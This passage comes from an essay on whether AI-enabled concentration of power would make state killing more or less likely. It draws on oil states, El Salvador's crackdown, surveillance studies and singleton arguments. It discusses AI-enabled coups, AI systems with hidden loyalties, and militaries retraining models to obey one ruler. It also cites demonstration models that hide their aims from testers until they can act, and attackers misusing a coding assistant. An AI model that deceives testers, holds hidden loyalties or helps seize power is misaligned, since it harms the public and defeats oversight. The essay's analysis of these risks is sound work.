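Most differences between oil states and a fully automated state make the comparison too optimistic. Rulers of oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and because oil runs out, they have some reason to prepare people for other work. The evidence on oil states also concerns schools, health and elections more than killing. Statistical studies link fuel income to more widespread repression, which is closer to the question, but repression includes imprisonment and torture as well as state killing.

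### Ruling without human supporters

AI could also give rulers longer time horizons. Oil seems to help autocrats stay in office longer, and AI systems that warn of plots might help more. By Olson's reasoning, a secure ruler might respect property that an insecure one would seize. But this would only help people whose property still yields enough tax to be worth waiting for.

The number of supporters a ruler needs would probably change more. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads some power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people with systems loyal to a single person. They also warn that AI systems might have hidden loyalties and that a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves. Once in power, a ruler could replace even the allies who had helped him. The argument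 assumes both AI that surpasses the best human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers, and the robots may take longer to develop.

In the earlier coalition example, a ruler with a million coins to spend neglected courts and policing unless he needed more than 20,000 supporters. If AI let him rule with only ten supporters, he could give each of them 100,000 coins and neglect everyone else. If he needed no supporters, the theory would not predict how he spent the money. He could spend it on courts, palaces or a war, as he wished.

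Human soldiers limit a ruler partly because they belong to the society they control. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through the country. The officers needed other people's cooperation to govern, and automated replacements could have made that cooperation unnecessary. He also thinks American soldiers would be very reluctant to help a president break the law, because they are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal to it too.

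There is some historical evidence that rulers shared power because they needed soldiers. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why elites gave ordinary people the vote. European governments passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when they needed mass armies and higher taxes, and industry needed educated workers. Automation would weaken all of these reasons for sharing power. Von Knebel doubts that elites extended the vote mainly because they feared armed revolt, since countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. But he excluded revolutions from the transitions he studied. Revolts also usually succeed because soldiers change sides, not because the crowd has guns.

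Rights can outlast the need that produced them. Britain released its last conscripts in 1963 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from the men it no longer called up. Half a century is a fairly long test, but an incomplete one, because both governments still depended on the same people as workers and taxpayers.

AI systems might also refuse unlawful orders, and in some respects they could be a better check than people. Nobody can bribe an AI system or threaten its family, and the Rwandan villagers whom Heldring studied show how readily people can obey murderous orders. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted this idea in the constitution it published for them in January 2026. The company notes that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to refuse such help, even to Anthropic. The constitution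 covers the company's general-access models, so it offers no assurance about a model that a government has had trained for its army.

But whoever controls an AI's training can change whether it refuses. A ruler who wants obedient human officers has to persuade or replace thousands of them, while a developer can retrain one model and copy it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Davidson told AXRP that current American law might even allow the military to program robots just to obey the commander in chief. Testing may not reveal the problem, since researchers have built demonstration models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Without the safeguards considered in a later section, a written commitment to refuse is much weaker evidence of restraint than an army whose members would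 have to agree.

### Exit, rivals and organised society

Threatening to leave gives people much less leverage over a ruler who doesn't mind losing them. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because too many of its workers were leaving for the West. A ruler who lived off machines would have less reason to build such a wall, so leaving might become easier. But it could become harder to find a country to move to, because other countries might not want newcomers who couldn't earn a living. Many German Jews died because other countries wouldn't admit them in the 1930s. Hiding income would also give people less leverage, partly because AI makes income easier to track and partly because people would have less of it to hide.

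Governments competing with other states have often gained by investing in their people. Educated workers made a country richer, and willing soldiers won its wars. One study that von Knebel cites found that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20 percent. If machines did the work and the fighting, governments would gain by investing in automation instead. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand over more and more functions to AI for fear of falling behind, and Drago and Laine worry that a country that taxed AI to support its citizens would lose ground to one that didn't. A later section covers whether a single AI power could end the rivalry between states.

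Power could also stay divided because many groups have capable AI. 80,000 Hours suggests that competition might keep giving ordinary people better models and let lagging companies catch up. So far this has largely happened. In late 2026, several American companies offer models of similar ability, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind them. That is good evidence that no company has a lasting monopoly on AI software.

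It is weaker evidence that coercive power will stay divided. Companies use some models they have not released, and downloading a model does not give a person the data centre to run it in. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. Competition among companies also doesn't stop a head of state from controlling all the AI in his army. And wider access to dangerous capabilities makes it easier for small groups to kill, which is one reason some people favour concentration.

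Organised society would also lose some of its leverage. A strike works because the employer or the government needs the strikers, and AI workers could replace them. Courts would still have judges, but if AI drafted the laws and carried them out, people might need other AI systems to understand what the government was doing. Paying everyone an income from AI profits would relieve poverty but, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, people would then depend on the government's payments, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes.

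A sudden gain in state capacity from AI could leave society so far behind that it gives up competing, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. But citizens, journalists and courts can also use AI to check official claims, organise and monitor officials. If both sides gained about equally, neither would have reason to give up.

Pensioners are a good counterexample to the claim that governments look after only those who produce. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend huge sums on them because they vote and most people expect to grow old. Their position differs somewhat from that of a whole population without work, because they have working relatives on whom the government depends. Still, their case suggests that elections can protect people without economic leverage, as long as the elections remain real. An AI-enabled takeover by a small group would probably remove that protection first.

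### Removal, succession and lock-in

Most of the dictators in Svolik's count fell to coups by insiders, and most of the rest to popular pressure. Both depend on people whom AI could replace or watch. If AI replaced all of a ruler's officers, he would face no coup from them and would not need to buy their loyalty. Protesters facing automated forces could not hope for soldiers to change sides.

The ruler's death would not necessarily end the regime either. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case for this. It considers what has ended stable institutions in the past and whether AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do, could prevent it. Founders die, and their successors have different aims or misunderstand the original ones. A regime with AGI could keep many digital copies of a detailed account of its aims,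 compare the copies regularly and repair any errors. AI systems trained to pursue these aims could apply them to new situations, perhaps by consulting a digital copy of a founder's mind. These systems wouldn't grow old, and other AI systems could check whether their aims had changed.

Such a regime would still need protection from outsiders, so Finnveden and his co-authors consider a case in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution and let it defend itself. They conclude that it could then pursue its aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim this would be technically possible but don't predict that anyone will do it. In a paper summarised in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill also lists AGI-enforced institutions and the first immortal beings among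 the developments that could fix the course of the future. He thinks people are fairly likely to develop such mechanisms within our lifetimes, but he is not very confident that the events themselves will occur.

There is good reason to doubt that a regime could make itself permanent. It would have to control its own AI systems reliably, and current methods for this are imperfect. A small error in the systems' aims could matter a great deal over a thousand years, and the systems that checked for errors might have the same ones. The founders would also have to agree on what to preserve. Many would want to be able to change their minds, and a ruler who lived for centuries might come to want different things. A regime that refused to adapt could lose to one that did, unless it had already eliminated its rivals. Past rulers who expected their regimes to last forever were all wrong, though none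 of them had AI.

These doubts count heavily against predictions that such a regime would last a million years, but much less against predictions that it would last a century. For people living under a murderous regime, the difference may hardly matter. A longer reign doesn't change the break-even chance in the ledger of lives saved and lost, because it multiplies the yearly savings and the yearly risks equally. But the ledger is based on the assumption that a mass killing happens once and then stops. In the past, a foreign invasion or the ruler's death often ended the worst killing. If neither could end it, one bad ruler could do far more harm than the historical averages suggest.

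### Would a rich and secure ruler be kind?

Abundance is the most hopeful part of the case for concentrated power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could create enough wealth to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. If Olson's ruler earned 1,000,000 from machines and gave his people just 1 percent of it, they would receive 10,000, twice what they kept when he depended on them. Giving away so small a share would hardly slow a country competing with its rivals, which answers much of Drago and Laine's worry. Abundance would also weaken the motive for taking people's land, since a very rich ruler could put his machines in deserts or at sea.

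Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how much people share with those who can't tax them, vote against them or threaten them. Rich countries give around 0.3 percent of their national income. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger and its owners shared it at the same rate, everyone else would receive about 30 percent of today's average income, or roughly $4,000 a year each. That would lift hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty and leave most people in rich countries much poorer than they are now. The money would also buy less than it does today if AI companies had driven up the price of land and energy.

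Cordella and Onder (2020) conclude in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* that a government can prevent violence by giving away much of its oil wealth, but may provoke it by giving away only a little. They also find that paying people directly prevents conflict better than sending the money to local governments. A ruler who wanted peace would therefore have to share much of his wealth, unless his security forces made resistance impossible.

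The second hopeful argument is that a ruler with nothing to fear has little reason to kill. Much state violence has been defensive, as when Rwanda's government turned on civilians while losing a war. A ruler with complete control would not need to shoot protesters, and cheap automated policing could prevent most murders. Such a regime might do well if judged only by violent deaths. Kulveit and colleagues fear this future but also expect it to have less crime.

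However, security removes a reason for generosity as well as a reason for cruelty. The oil rulers whom Eibl and Hertog studied built schools because they were afraid. A selfish ruler who was completely safe would probably be indifferent to his people, and his treatment of them would depend largely on whether they stood in the way of something he wanted. He would also have to become safe first, and Harff's findings suggest that mass killing is most likely during abrupt changes of power. Even after the real plots have stopped, a ruler may go on suspecting new ones for a long time, as Stalin did.

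AI would not remove the last condition, a ruler's beliefs, which would matter more as the other seven weakened. The Nazis lost weapons they badly needed by deporting Jewish arms workers, but they would have lost none if machines had done the work. A humane ruler could also protect an unpopular minority without worrying that his supporters would desert him. 80,000 Hours thinks that people willing to seize power are quite likely to have other bad traits, but allows that someone might take power reluctantly to stop a dangerous race to build AI. There is no good way to estimate how often each kind of person would win. Past dictators are a poor guide, because even the worst of them needed people willing to carry out their orders.

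## What surveillance and mass policing do to violence today

No government yet rules without human soldiers and officials, but several have recently increased their control over their own people. El Salvador is the most useful case because its government ended very high levels of killing and took control of nearly every institution within a few years. It relied on soldiers, police and prisons, with very little AI. China, Russia and some Western cities have used AI tools more, but the effects of those tools on violence are much harder to see.

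### When El Salvador's homicide rate fell

For decades two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, controlled many Salvadoran neighbourhoods and extorted the residents. The table's figures to 2024 come from El Salvador Info's *El Salvador Homicide Rate in 2025*. The 2025 figures come from The Tico Times' *El Salvador Reports Record Low Homicide Rate Due To Gang Crackdown* (2026), and the latest count comes from Vasquez's *El Salvador's Bukele Claims Nation on Path to Becoming 'Safest'* (2026).

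| Year | Homicides | Per 100,000 people | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6,656 | 103 | Peak |
| 2016 | 5,280 | 81 | |
| 2017 | 3,962 | 60 | |
| 2018 | 3,346 | 50 | |
| 2019 | 2,398 | 36 | Nayib Bukele becomes president in June |
| 2020 | 1,341 | 21 | |
| 2021 | 1,147 | 18 | |
| 2022 | 496 | 7.8 | State of exception begins in March |
| 2023 | 154 | 2.4 | |
| 2024 | 114 | 1.9 | |
| 2025 | 82 | 1.3 | |
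| 2026, to mid-October | 49 | about 1.0, scaled to a full year | |

El Salvador's homicide rate halved before Bukele took office, and by 2021 it was 82 percent below its peak. The causes are disputed. Bukele credits his Territorial Control Plan, which sent police and soldiers into dangerous areas. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, suggested in 2020 that the gangs had decided to kill less. According to El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, Crisis Group compared the 22 municipalities the plan prioritised with similar ones and found no significant difference in the drop in homicides.

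US indictments allege that Bukele's officials negotiated with MS-13 from 2019, offering easier prison conditions and protection from extradition in return for fewer murders and help in elections. Bukele denies that any talks took place. Such a peace can be fragile. During a truce under an earlier government, the homicide rate fell from 71 in 2011 to 42 in 2012, but it rose to the 2015 peak after the truce broke down.

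In March 2022 gangs in El Salvador murdered 87 people in three days. MS-13 later suggested it had felt betrayed by the government. The legislature declared a state of exception, which suspended several constitutional rights and let police arrest people without a warrant. The prison population grew from 40,000 to 100,000 by the end of the year.

### How much the crackdown achieved

*Crime Impacts of El Salvador's Crackdown Policy* (Santos, Silverio-Murillo and colleagues, 2026) compared El Salvador with a weighted mix of Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico, whose combined homicide rate had closely matched El Salvador's since 2019. By this measure, the crackdown cut homicides by about 80 percent. The statistical test is weak because it involved only seven countries. El Salvador diverged most from its comparison group, but it would have had a one-in-seven chance of doing so even if the crackdown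 had no effect.

The researchers also compared El Salvador's 14 departments with Honduras's 18 and reported a 48 percent reduction in the homicide rate. That figure comes from a coefficient of −0.477 on the logarithm of the rate, which converts to a reduction of 38 percent, not 48. The simple averages suggest a larger effect, since the monthly rate fell by 62 percent in El Salvador and hardly changed in Honduras.

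The earlier decline might also have continued without a crackdown. The rate fell by an average of 25 percent a year between 2015 and 2021, and at that pace it would have reached about 5.7 in 2025, more than four times the official figure. The crackdown therefore probably reduced killing a great deal, even on assumptions that favour its critics.

It is less clear how the crackdown reduced homicides. Santos and colleagues attribute about half of the 48 percent fall they estimate to mass detention. They found that a 1 percent rise in detentions went with a 0.15 percent fall in homicides, and multiplied this by a 150 percent rise in detentions to get about 23 percent. But such multiplication works only for small changes. Compounded over a 150 percent rise, the same relationship implies a fall of about 13 percent, so detention would explain less than a third of the effect. Much of the rest could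 be deterrence, since gang members who were still free had good reason to hide.

Other countries have struggled to copy the policy. Ecuador sent soldiers into its streets and prisons in January 2024. Homicides fell that year but reached a record in 2025.

### Deaths outside the official count

El Salvador's government has kept detailed crime statistics secret since 2022. El Salvador Now's *Discrepancy Persists in El Salvador's Violent Death Toll Since 2022* (2025) reports that police and forensic totals differ, and that the government's tally of days without homicides leaves out killings by police and violent deaths in prison. The official homicide count also excludes bodies found in hidden graves. Since 2019 it has excluded alleged gang members killed in clashes with security forces, which may explain some of the drop in the count between 2018 and 2019.

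The known omissions from El Salvador's 2024 homicide count are small. ABC News' *El Salvador closes 2024 with a record low number of homicides* mentions five suspects killed in shootouts that year, and El Salvador Now's *September closes with six homicides* (2024) mentions seven sets of remains found by September. Including them would raise the total from 114 to 126, though nobody knows how many bodies remain hidden.

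Some evidence of greater safety doesn't depend on police figures. In household surveys, street robbery fell by 29 percent after the crackdown, but assault did not change measurably. Human Rights Watch, one of the government's strongest critics, also found that Salvadorans across the country consistently say they feel safer, as Pappier (2026) told a commission of the US Congress in *Statement of Juan Pappier*.

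Deaths in custody are the largest group missing from the count. CR Hoy's *Denuncian más de 450 muertes en cárceles de El Salvador* (2026) reports that the rights group Cristosal had documented 454, with signs of violence in 87. Another group, Socorro Jurídico Humanitario, had counted 588 in 56 months, according to Diario Co Latino's *SJH denuncia 588 muertes en centros penales* (2026). The U.S. State Department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* gives the security minister's figure as 115 by July 2024.

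The 588 deaths come to about 126 a year, or 2 per 100,000 inhabitants, which is more than the official homicide rate. But they can't all be killings, because some prisoners die of natural causes. The death rate among detainees by this count is roughly 150 per 100,000 a year, less than half the rate in US state prisons in 2019. American prisoners are older on average, and rights groups have probably missed some Salvadoran deaths, so the comparison doesn't rule out state killing. But it does mean that the total is weaker evidence of it than the cases with signs of violence and former prisoners' accounts of beatings and denied medical care.

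Even if the state caused all 588 deaths, adding them to the 2025 homicide rate gives 3.3 per 100,000, less than a fifth of the 2021 rate. The crackdown has so far saved many more people than it has killed.

### The price in liberty

Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: El Salvador* (2026) estimates that El Salvador holds 118,000 prisoners, or 1.9 percent of its population. That is about 78,000 more than before the crackdown, so the extra prisoners together lose about 78,000 years of freedom each year. If homicides would otherwise have stayed at their 2021 level, the policy saves about 1,000 people a year, or 40,000 years of life, assuming each would have lived another 40 years. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many prisoners are guilty, how bad the prisons are, and how much the rest of the population gains from living without extortion.

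Bukele says that rights groups "don't consider not being killed, raped, or assaulted to be human rights", according to *El Salvador achieves record low homicides* (2025), published by El Salvador in English, a site favourable to his government. That complaint is reasonable against anyone who counts only the harm the state does. He also argues that police everywhere make mistakes and that the courts will release the innocent.

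The courts have done little to support that. By late 2026 police had arrested more than 93,000 people, and almost 90 percent of them were in jail without trial. The law now allows some suspects to be held for five years before trial. Police officers told Human Rights Watch they had daily arrest quotas and orders to re-arrest people judges had released. Amnesty International (2026) found that in many cases police had neither a warrant nor a prior investigation. Bukele has announced early release for about 5,000 people accused of occasional collaboration with gangs, but insists they are guilty.

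Bukele began removing the checks on his power before the crackdown. In May 2021 his party's legislators replaced the attorney general and all five judges of the constitutional court. He won a second term in 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote, although the constitution banned immediate re-election. In July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits, and in 2025 it also imposed a 30 percent tax on foreign funding for organisations. The same year, the authorities arrested several prominent critics, and at least 140 journalists and human rights defenders fled the country.

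This order of events suggests that the crackdown made it easier to extend a concentration of power that had already begun. A president whom voters credit with ending the gangs can abolish term limits with little political backlash. His supporters can fairly say that the public chose this. But if a later government used the same prisons against its opponents, Salvadorans would have few independent judges or organisations left to stop it.

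### Cameras, facial recognition and violent crime

Salvadoran police often arrested people based on tattoos, appearance or anonymous calls. Better identification might let a government catch killers without jailing so many other people, which is probably the most attractive promise of AI in policing.

Ordinary cameras have done little to reduce violence. In 2019 the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues combined 76 evaluations of closed-circuit television from four decades. Crime fell by about 13 percent in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them, but the drop was mainly in vehicle and property crime, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. Piza and other researchers later studied microphones that detect gunshots in Kansas City and Chicago. The systems helped police collect evidence but did not reduce the number of people shot.

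The evidence on facial recognition is more encouraging but less certain. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024) studied 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020, comparing those whose police had adopted the technology with those that had not yet done so. Adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence. But cities chose when to adopt it, and their police may have added other tools or detectives at the same time, which could also have reduced violence. Police in this period mostly used facial recognition to identify suspects from photographs, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of scanning crowds in real time.

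London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. The arrests show that the system finds wanted people, but not that it reduced violence, because police might have caught some of them anyway and other offenders may have taken their place.

Predicting who will kill is much harder than recognising someone who already has. Suppose that 1,000 of El Salvador's 6.3 million people would commit a murder next year, which is roughly the number of homicides in 2021, and that a system correctly classified 99 percent of future killers and 99 percent of everyone else. It would flag 990 future killers and about 63,000 innocent people. Jailing everyone it flagged would resemble the state of exception. The system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 6,400 if half of those it flagged were to be future killers. Better technology would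 also not remove arrest quotas, which give officers a reason to arrest people regardless of guilt.

### Surveillance and political control

The evidence that AI helps rulers control dissent is stronger than the evidence that it prevents murder. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, matched reports of unrest across China with police contracts for facial recognition. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. To test whether it worked, the paper compared how different places responded to weather that usually brings protest. This weather led to less protest where police had already bought more facial recognition.

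Using weather makes this more convincing than simply comparing places with and without cameras. But the measure of unrest comes from news reports, which censorship can also reduce. Places that bought facial recognition may also have strengthened other controls. A fall in protest also doesn't show that violent deaths fell, since nobody dies in most protests.

The same economists later found, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy Chinese facial recognition in years of unrest. Their political institutions tend to get worse in the same period, though the purchases may be a symptom of this rather than a cause. In an earlier study of Chinese counties, the political scientist Xu Xu found that new digital surveillance systems led local governments to arrest more activists and provide fewer public goods. This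 is direct but local evidence that rulers who can identify their opponents will spend less on pleasing everyone else.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six AI systems already in use, three of them in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. Moscow's metro introduced one of the others, Sfera, as a way to pay fares by face. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests, and they detained many past protesters before public holidays, when no protest had yet begun. In Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs, a policing platform combines medical, location and electricity records. It flags people using simple rules rather than machine learning, so mass detention there did not require advanced AI.

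Human review was not always an effective check. Israel's army says analysts verify the targets that its Lavender system suggests in Gaza, but according to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and mainly checked that the person was male. In the United States, police who search a private company's network of number-plate cameras have to log a reason, but they often enter one too vague to audit.

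The six cases can't show how often AI systems lead to abuse, because the study looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that restrain them for later work. It also did not measure crime. One case does favour democracies, since Amsterdam tested an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud, found that it wrongly flagged foreigners more often, and scrapped it. This was the only one of the six systems that a government had formally dismantled.

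### Does AI favour the police or the attacker?

The argument so far assumes that AI strengthens law enforcers more than lawbreakers. Samuel Hammond, an economist, disputes this in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). The federal bureaucracy grew when railways and the telegraph let nineteenth-century American politicians monitor distant officials. AI makes monitoring far cheaper again, but Hammond expects private organisations to benefit more than liberal governments, because they adopt new technology faster and constitutional rights restrain them less. For example, a landlord or employer can make surveillance a condition of entry, while an American court can't even force a defendant to testify against himself.

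If AI also gives criminals powerful new tools, governments that react slowly will fail to protect people, who will then buy protection elsewhere. Hammond imagines neighbourhoods with their own drones and face-recognising doorbells, and cities that are run as companies and scan every visitor. He cites ride-sharing as a precedent, saying it cut taxis' share of trips in New York from about 90 to 10 percent in five years and moved much of the job of regulating drivers from a public commission to private platforms. He considers this the default outcome if government hardly changes, but hopes it will adapt.

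The taxi comparison is weak on violence because Uber never had to fight an armed opponent, while a private city would still depend on some state to keep armed rivals away. El Salvador's gangs were already private powers that taxed and controlled neighbourhoods, and a fairly poor government broke their control within months once it was willing to jail vast numbers of people. However, the gangs had little advanced technology, so their defeat doesn't show how better-equipped groups would fare.

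The clearest evidence that AI helps attackers comes from computer crime. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000, work that would earlier have taken a team. Governments use AI for attack as well. In November the company reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used the same tool to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets, and had broken into a few of them.

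Defenders can use the same abilities. In an August 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military research agency, automated systems found 54 of 70 flaws planted in widely used software and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. The advantage depends on who acts first. A large software company may fix a flaw within days, but a hospital or town council can take months to install the repair.

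Cyberattacks, AI assistance and cheap drones have not yet made private killing common in countries where it was rare. Few cyberattacks kill anyone. A London hospital trust concluded that delays caused by a ransomware attack in 2024 contributed to one patient's death, but AI had no known part in that attack. AI-assisted violence has been limited too. A soldier who blew up a car outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, according to police. He injured seven people and killed only himself. Armed groups in Colombia have used cheap drones against soldiers and police, and Haiti's government has used them against gangs, but human pilots fly most of these drones.

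The larger claims on both sides are inferences about stronger AI. The main one for enforcement is that AI could end the shortage of people to do the watching. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff and roughly 180,000 informants, together one for every 60 inhabitants. AI systems that can read messages and follow video might do much of that work for a small fraction of the cost. But East Germany collapsed that year anyway, partly because its leaders did not order their forces to shoot. Cheap surveillance would therefore secure a ruler only if his forces would act on it.

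The strongest reason to think attackers would have the advantage is that a few people could kill millions with a weapon such as an engineered virus. Police can tolerate missing some burglars, but they would have to stop every such group. Defenders would have advantages too, including control of large data centres and the ability to screen DNA orders, and nobody knows which side would gain more.

If attackers did gain more, power might still end up concentrated. Hammond expects that governments will be tempted by totalitarian controls if they see AI as a threat to their sovereignty, much as Salvadorans accepted the state of exception after the murders of March 2022. In his forecast for the 2040s, some countries become police states and others collapse, and strong states then use AI to conquer their failed neighbours and restore order.

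## Would one dominant AI power end war between states?

Conquest states such as the Inca empire stopped much of the fighting inside their borders, but some of it moved to the frontier. Only a power that ruled or disarmed the whole world would have no frontier. AI might make such a power possible, and some writers think the world may come to need one.

### The case for a single power

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control such things as taxes and territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine, and it could leave people alone apart from enforcing a few rules, such as a ban on war. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because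 bands have already given way to chiefdoms, city-states and nations, a trend much like the one Morris describes.

A singleton would end arms races because it would have no rivals. Two rival states may both prefer that neither builds a new weapon, but each builds it for fear that the other will. Hobbes noticed that the kings of his day faced one another like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers. He didn't conclude that they needed a common ruler, because their subjects could still work and prosper. His reasoning is much less convincing now that states have nuclear weapons.

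Bostrom's later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. That would be over 8,000 people today, enough to destroy every large city.

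The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, people's motives vary so widely that someone will always want to do harm, police can't reliably stop every small group, and no institution can reliably stop states. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

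Bostrom's general remedy against small groups is policing that can stop an attack while it is being prepared. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI checks the recordings and alerts human officers. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. A single country that refused to take part could endanger everyone else, so some authority would have to compel it.

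Policing at home does not remove governments' reasons to attack one another. The Cold War became more stable in the 1960s, once both sides had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, especially missiles on submarines. If a new technology had made submarines easy to find, whoever fired first might have escaped retaliation, and each side would have feared that the other was about to fire. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might have this effect. He adds that stronger control at home may have made past wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on modern states' taxes, conscription and propaganda. A global authority could order every state to disarm and could send inspectors to check that they had.

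This is the best argument for a dominant AI power, but it depends on a black ball that may not exist. Bostrom leaves open whether one does, and says the case for surveillance and global governance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a reply to his paper, complains that critics often overlook this condition. Narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA, would also deal with some of the dangers.

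### Nuclear weapons and world policemen

Morris thinks nuclear weapons made it impossible for one power to unite the world through war. By his account, even a nuclear exchange in the 1980s aimed only at the other side's weapons would probably have killed 300 million people on the first day. Judging by history, only a productive war could create a world government, but such a war between great powers would have destroyed the societies it was supposed to unite.

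Morris thinks another arrangement had already begun to replace them. By the eighteenth century, governments could control the seas directly, and Britain grew rich by protecting trade as well as by ruling territory. After defeating Napoleon in 1815, it became what Morris calls a "globocop", a power able to police the world's oceans. Morris writes in *Once and Future Warfare* that few governments dared to fight without British approval before 1914. The United States took over this role and has held it even more firmly since 1989.

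The risk of war grows when the dominant power weakens. From the 1870s Germany and the United States caught up with Britain, new weapons made old military calculations unreliable, and governments began to think that waiting was riskier than fighting. Morris believes this led to the First World War, and in 2012 he saw alarming similarities in the rise of China and the spread of robotic weapons. He asks whether preserving American power is the best hope for peace, but leaves the question open.

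Britain's record in Europe is a serious problem for this account. Between 1853 and 1871 the great powers fought one another in the Crimean War, in Italy, and in the Austro-Prussian and Franco-Prussian wars. Britain fought in the Crimean War and stopped none of the others. Its prime minister hinted in 1863 that Denmark would not have to face an attack alone, but when Prussia and Austria invaded the next year, Britain stayed out. Its navy couldn't stop an army from crossing a land border. Morris himself says that wars between 1861 and 1871 helped to create Britain's rivals.

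The Concert of Europe, in which the great powers consulted one another about disputes, probably did at least as much as British dominance to make the decades after 1815 more peaceful. Britain was more effective at keeping the peace at sea, where it suppressed much piracy and slave trading, but it also used its navy to attack China.

A dominant power evidently keeps the peace only where it can stop the fighting. A country that led the world in AI but couldn't disable its rivals' nuclear missiles would be in a position like Britain's, strong in some places and unable to act in others. A singleton would not have this weakness, so Britain's failures are only weak evidence that a singleton would fail to keep the peace. But a country would probably have to be in a position like Britain's before it could become a singleton, and its rivals would be watching its progress.

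### How rivals might react to a lead

The main danger is that a rival will attack before the leading state becomes dominant. Suppose two states divide something worth 100 equally, and one expects to gain an AI lead that will let it take 90. It could promise to keep sharing equally, but nobody could enforce the promise. If the other state thinks a war now would leave it with 30, it does better to fight than to accept 10 later. But if nuclear retaliation would leave it with only 5, it does better to accept the 10. Nuclear weapons may therefore protect the leader from attack, provided that the rival expects to survive under its dominance.

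Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI could give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way indefinitely by every means of power. The United States would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which is very hard when one surviving submarine can destroy many cities. But rivals might fear such an advantage even if it is impossible. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

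The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive strike on the Soviet Union to stop its rise as a nuclear power, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of these targets belonged to a nuclear-armed state.

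*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) analyses three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. It finds that a state is relatively more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival's. The precedents fit this finding, since under both Russell's proposal and the American plan, a nuclear power would have attacked another country to stop it from becoming a nuclear power. The leading state may therefore be the most likely to start a war, and the promised end of arms races would come only after it had stopped all others from catching up.

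Burdette and three colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, also examined six ways AI could cause a major war and thought it probably wouldn't. These judgements depend on how leaders reason. The newsletter Import AI (2025) points out that the risk rises if leaders believe in powerful AI, so a government that fully informed them about it could make war more likely.

The leader could try to reassure its rivals, but Patell and Guest see two difficulties. Breaking a promise might do serious harm to a country today but almost none once AI had made it vastly richer and stronger. The country's aims could also change, because new leaders take office or because having so much power changes the current ones. Patell and Guest think partial reassurance might still be enough, since rivals can't be sure that dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it or that it would use it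 against them. The firmest guarantee would make it impossible for the leader to destroy other states. But a leader that gave up that power might also be unable to disarm them, and the case for a singleton requires that it can.

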